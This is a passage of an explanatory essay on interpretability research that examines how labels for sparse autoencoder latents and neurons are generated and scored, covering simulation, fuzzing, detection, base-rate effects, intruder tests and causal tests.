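A network whose vectors are perfectly compositional may still mishandle new combinations. In the first set of coloured shapes, the vectors are exactly additive: a red circle is (2, 1), a red square (2, 3), a blue circle (5, 1) and a blue square (5, 3). Suppose that a later layer learns to recognise squares from the first three objects only. It could learn to answer "square" whenever the second number is larger than the first. This rule gives the right answer for all three objects but the wrong one for the blue square.

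The vector for the blue square is exactly where addition predicts, so the failure comes from the rule applied to it. A rule that tested only whether the second number was above 2 would have succeeded, but nothing in the three training examples favours that rule over the other. Compositional vectors make it possible for a network to learn a general rule, but they don't ensure that it will. This is consistent with Andreas's finding that the compositionality of networks' messages correlated only moderately with how well their performance held up on new objects.

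If a probe or an autoencoder fails on a new combination, the model may still handle it correctly, because its later layers may read the activation differently. A direct test would have to withhold combinations of familiar concepts from the language model's training text, then examine the model's answers and activations separately. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, even for testing the extraction methods alone.

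## Whether a label says what the discovered item means

A label such as "Arabic script" is a hypothesis about when an item is active, and often about what the item does. The hypothesis can be wrong even if the item belongs to the model and combines predictably with others.

### Writing a label and testing it

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and then to test the labels. Researchers soon applied this procedure, automated interpretation, to sparse autoencoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version in concrete steps:

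1. Record the item's strength on every token of 50,000 text fragments, and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments on which the item is strongest, and give five of them to GPT-4 with the strengths marked. GPT-4 writes a label.
3. Give the label to GPT-3.5, along with five more of the strongest fragments and five random ones. GPT-3.5 predicts the item's strength on each token.
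4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Researchers call the last two steps simulation. Suppose the actual strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 2. Predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 0 correlate with them at 0.98, while predictions of 0, 8, 0 and 0 correlate at −0.42.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposes cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and several short texts, and decides which texts activate the item. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens highlighted, and the model decides whether those tokens fit the label. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, each test costs about $600–700 per 100,000 items, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

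The researchers tried these tests on more than 500 latents. For each one, Llama wrote a label from 40 active texts and then used it in the tests on 100 active and 100 inactive texts. The median accuracy was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted the texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

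Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Llama labelled one latent as verbs that link a subject to additional information, a label that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The latent responded to phrases such as "is needed" in "This is needed because". The scorer could recognise such a verb when it was highlighted, but these verbs are so common that the label was little help in choosing the right texts.

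Scores changed little in the following year. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It sorts texts into bands by how strongly they activate a latent, then has the scorer predict each text's band from the label. This tests whether the label captures differences in activation strength, which a yes-or-no answer cannot show.

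*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing labels. One model writes the labels and another tests them, then they swap roles. The tests also include harder texts, on which the latent is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. Without these texts, a label could pass by getting the general subject right, even if it didn't distinguish the latent from similar ones.

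### Passing the test without reading the label

How researchers build a test can reveal its answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents from GPT-2 Small. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents and their labels. The active texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, the middle one.

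Chen wrote a rule that ignores both the label and the words, and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of active and inactive texts judged correctly, was 0.979. The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838.

The website had not stored which tokens were highlighted, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the highlights in the inactive texts were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the highlighted tokens and doesn't depend on their positions in the inactive texts, scored 0.969.

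The language models may not have taken the shortcut, since they were usually right in the few cases where the position of the highlight suggested the wrong answer. Chen also ran simulation on 49 latents with a commercial model. The average correlation was 0.478 on the website's texts and 0.331 on texts cut at random points, although the two sets also differed in length. The latents ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When Chen shuffled the labels among the latents, the correlation on the randomly cut texts fell to 0.013.

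The labels therefore contain real information, but a score of 0.84 means little unless researchers also report how well shuffled labels and label-free rules score on the same texts. Even a label that passes these checks may not describe anything the model learned, since labels for untrained networks were also accurate.

### Why an accurate label can be nearly useless

Paulo and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but they note that a latent is active in less than 0.01% of the contexts that matter for evaluating it. This difference in proportions greatly affects what a label's score means.

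Suppose an item is active on 1 token in 10,000, and predictions based on its label include 90% of the tokens where it is active and 10% of the tokens where it is not. In a million tokens, the item is active on 100. The predictions include 90 of those, plus 99,990 of the other 999,900. Only 90 of the 100,080 predictions are right, or fewer than 1 in 1,000.

| Measure | Equal numbers of active and inactive tokens | Ordinary text |
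|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of predicted activations that are real | 90% | 0.09% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual activity | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns because it gives the two error rates equal weight, however rare the item is. It measures how well the label separates active tokens from inactive ones. But someone who used the label to pick out tokens where the item is active would almost always be wrong.

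A sample of 100 inactive texts is also too small to measure a label's false-positive rate accurately enough for a rare item. If a label wrongly selects 1% of inactive examples, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). For an item as rare as the one above, fewer than 1% of that label's predictions would be right. For half to be right, it could wrongly select only about 1 in 11,000 inactive tokens.

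### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how some measures reward the wrong label. Its example is an imagined neuron that responds to pets. Pictures of two dogs and a cat activate the neuron, while pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either.

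| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common way to check a label is to show people the inputs on which an item is strongest and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, the share of the item's inputs that the label fits. If the item means "pet", the label "animal" would get a perfect score despite being too broad. Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the item, would catch this error but could not distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too narrow.

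Researchers tested 18 measures of how well a label fits an item by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including correlation and intersection over union. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mix of random texts and the texts that activated the item most strongly, as the 2023 procedure does.

The examples used to write a label can also make it too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that Llama first labelled using the examples that activated it most strongly. The label described a buffer that separates or protects things, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Llama wrote another label using examples at all activation strengths. This one also covered zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 and 0.93. The latent seems to respond partly to spelling, which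 was not apparent from the strongest examples alone.

Including weaker examples can also make a label worse. Another latent responded most strongly to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the label based on its strongest examples scored 0.89 on both tests. When Llama was given examples at all strengths, it wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Sampling all strengths gave better labels on average, but this case shows that a low score may be due to the label rather than the latent.

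### Concepts created by the choice of texts

Strong and weak examples from one collection of texts may all support the same label, while another collection would suggest a different one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

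Suppose an item's strength on a sentence is the sum of two scores from 0 to 3, one for how much the sentence concerns music and another for how much it concerns dates. In a collection of song reviews that rarely mention dates, the sentences on which the item is strongest all concern music. In a history encyclopedia that rarely mentions music, they all concern dates. Each collection suggests a clear but incomplete label, which would pass tests on further texts from the same collection.

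The illusion also affects combinations of neurons, so labeling directions instead of single neurons doesn't remove it. A better safeguard is to test a label on a different kind of text from the one that suggested it. Writing labels from some articles and testing them on others is not enough if all the articles come from the same source.

The choice of texts also determines which items can receive a label. In ten million tokens of one web collection, 15% of the latents in a large Gemma dictionary were never active. Paulo and colleagues found that only 1% were never active in another collection, which was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

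### Labels for inputs and labels for effects

A label may describe the texts that activate an item without describing how the item affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. This effect is much easier to describe than the contexts that activate the latent. Words about reputation are likely to come next in those contexts, but the contexts have no simple property in common. A label based on the input texts therefore scored only 0.6 on detection.

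To test labels for effects, they had the model write text normally and again while they intervened on the latent. They then measured how much more probable a second model found the label after reading the altered text:

S = average log p(z | altered text) − average log p(z | normal text)

Here z is the label. If the second model gives z a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, the difference in natural logarithms is about 1.4. Comparisons are fair only at a fixed intervention strength, because a strong enough change to any latent can make the model repeat the same few words, and such text is easy to describe.

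Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so some latents that seem uninterpretable may just have the wrong kind of label.

Conversely, a plausible label for the input sometimes doesn't predict the effect. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested ten latents from Gemma 2 9B against their labels. One label was "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts" (JSON is a format for storing data). For each label, a benchmark supplied some texts that fitted it and others that did not, including a few on the same topic. On average, a text that fitted the label activated the latent more strongly than one that did not 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

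Each latent was compared with a direction that a language-model agent built from 25 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was written to express the labelled concept and the other to avoid it. These directions ranked the texts correctly 89% of the time. The labels therefore described the new directions better than the latents they were written for.

Amplifying the latents worked even less well. A language model rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. The combined score averaged 0.02 for the latents and 0.20 for the new directions, and only the JSON latent scored above zero at any strength. The test was small, with ten concepts, and even 0.20 is low. But it shows that amplifying a latent chosen by its label may not produce the labelled effect.

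### Where human categories return

Human categories influence labels even when no person writes them. The labelling model learned its words from human writing, and it follows instructions that people wrote. In Paulo and colleagues' procedure, the instructions specify a short description and include sample labels, such as common idioms in text with positive sentiment. These instructions are unlikely to produce a good label for a concept that takes a page to explain.

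Researchers choose the texts, how much of each to show, and which inactive examples to include. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token excerpts and expected their method to do poorly on latents that depend on longer passages. The judge is either a person or a language model trained on human writing, so it may miss the same things as the labelling model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses different models for labelling and judging, which reduces the risk that they agree only because they are the same model, but both were still trained on human writing.

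An item that tracks a real property may therefore get a vague label and a low score because English has no convenient description for that property. An item with no consistent meaning would get the same result, so the score can't distinguish the two.

### Finding the odd one out

One response is to test whether the active texts have something in common without asking anyone to name it. Chang and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. People saw several words from one topic, plus an intruder that didn't belong, and had to find the intruder. This was easy if the topic was coherent.

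Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. Each question showed four texts that activated a latent at similar strengths and one, the intruder, that didn't. The active tokens were highlighted, as were, on average, the same number of random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

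People were right 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% of the time when the four active texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. People's scores and Claude Sonnet 3.5's had a rank correlation of 0.85, though people generally did better. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so a weak judge can make latents look much less interpretable than they are.

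Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 latents had a correlation of 0.87. But the human testers were the researchers, who knew the field well, and each latent in this comparison had only three to five questions. The random highlights may also have made some intruders easier to find, for example by marking an "of" next to an unrelated noun. The result is good evidence that many latents have a pattern people can recognise, but it may overstate how easily other people would recognise it.

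In another version, all five texts activated the latent, but one activated it more strongly or more weakly than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B picked out one weak example from among four of the strongest in 51% of trials, but one strong example from among four weak ones in only about 13%. Accuracy should stay near 20% in both cases if a latent only marks a concept as present or absent, because strong and weak examples would then look alike. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents don't have a single on-or-off meaning, but they did not find clear evidence that strength measures how much of a concept is present.

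An intruder test works better for unfamiliar concepts, because the tester can recognise a pattern without having a word for it. But it is less useful for reading a model, since picking the right intruder doesn't show what the pattern is. Two testers could choose the same intruder for different reasons.

### Comparison with concepts that people annotated

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether methods find the concepts that people find in the same texts. They used 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages, each with a few concepts written down by human annotators. They averaged Gemma 2 9B's activations over all the tokens in each text. Each method then had to return five concepts from this average without seeing the text.

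They compared three methods. In the first, a language model condensed the labels of a sparse autoencoder's most distinctive active latents into five concepts. The second was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The third, called HARP, gave a language-model agent a searchable collection of 26 million activations, each with the text it came from. The agent looked up activations similar to the target, named what their texts had in common, and built a direction for that concept. It then removed the direction from the target and searched again.

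The language model GPT-5-mini scored the results for importance and coverage. Importance measures how relevant each returned concept is, and coverage measures how many of the passage's main concepts the five returned concepts capture together. When the model used the human annotations, a returned concept counted as important if it was related to any annotated concept. Coverage was 1 if the list captured all the annotated concepts, 0.5 if it captured some, and 0 if none.

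For example, suppose annotators described a bill with "fishing", "taxation" and "Alaska". A method that returns "fishing quotas", "tax credits", "legal language", "dates" and "sports" gets an importance of 2/5, or 0.4, and a coverage of 0.5. The coverage score is very coarse, since a list that captured only fishing would also get 0.5.

The judge also scored each list from 0 to 5 against the passage itself, which let it give credit for concepts the annotators had left out. It was instructed to give low scores to generic concepts such as "legal language".

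HARP scored highest on importance and coverage for both collections, whether the judge used the passages or the annotations. Its coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other methods. The judge marked 24% of the activation oracle's later concepts for bills and 31% of those for Wikipedia as near-duplicates. The autoencoder's concepts were rarely repetitive but often generic.

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that trained methods do not yet reveal much that a search through their training texts would miss. That conclusion may be too strong for autoencoders, because the comparison tests the latents, their labels and the method for choosing among them all at once, so good latents with vague labels would have scored badly. Autoencoders also learn from the activations of single tokens, so an average over a whole passage is an unusual input for them.

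HARP initially did poorly on the bills because its collection contained few legal documents, and it improved once the researchers added more. The concepts it found therefore depended on the texts available for comparison, as with the illusion in BERT.

### When the right label would be unfamiliar

Agreement with annotators is a sensible test of how well labels summarise a passage, but a poor test of whether they describe what the model represents. A language model might track the length of a line or the likely next word while it processes a bill. No annotator would list these among the bill's main concepts, so a label that correctly described them would score zero.

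The same problem arises with unfamiliar concepts. Judging a label against the passage instead of the annotations helps only if the judge can recognise the concept. But if researchers stopped checking labels against human judgment, they might accept descriptions that only sound profound. They need a test that can distinguish true labels from false ones regardless of how familiar the labels are.

Someone who has studied an item's examples, or learned a new word for it, can test their understanding by predicting which further texts will activate it. The AlphaZero study similarly tested grandmasters on new puzzles without naming the concepts. Failed predictions are harder to interpret than successful ones, because the item may have no consistent meaning or the person may not have learned it yet. If predictions improve with more examples, the second explanation becomes more likely.

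A more demanding test replaces the latents' real strengths with strengths predicted from their labels, and measures how much worse the language model performs. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results. The base-rate problem may partly explain them. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a false-prediction rate of 1% would activate about 1,300 wrong latents on every token, while the real number active is often around 50. Unlike balanced accuracy, this test penalises such mistakes according to how much they worsen the model's performance.

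How much a successful prediction shows about a label depends on what is being predicted. Natural language autoencoders turn a whole activation into a written description, then try to rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that success shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activation, not that it correctly says what the activation does. In principle, the network that rebuilds the activation could learn to read the description as a code, even if the description's ordinary English meaning were false.

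Causal tests measure how an item's activation affects the model's output. A researcher can remove the item in some texts, record which output words become less likely, and check whether the same change occurs in new texts. This requires no label, so it doesn't disadvantage unfamiliar concepts. If the effect is regular, the researcher can then test whether a proposed label predicts it better than a shuffled label does, including in texts where the label's usual meaning and the item's past behaviour suggest different results.
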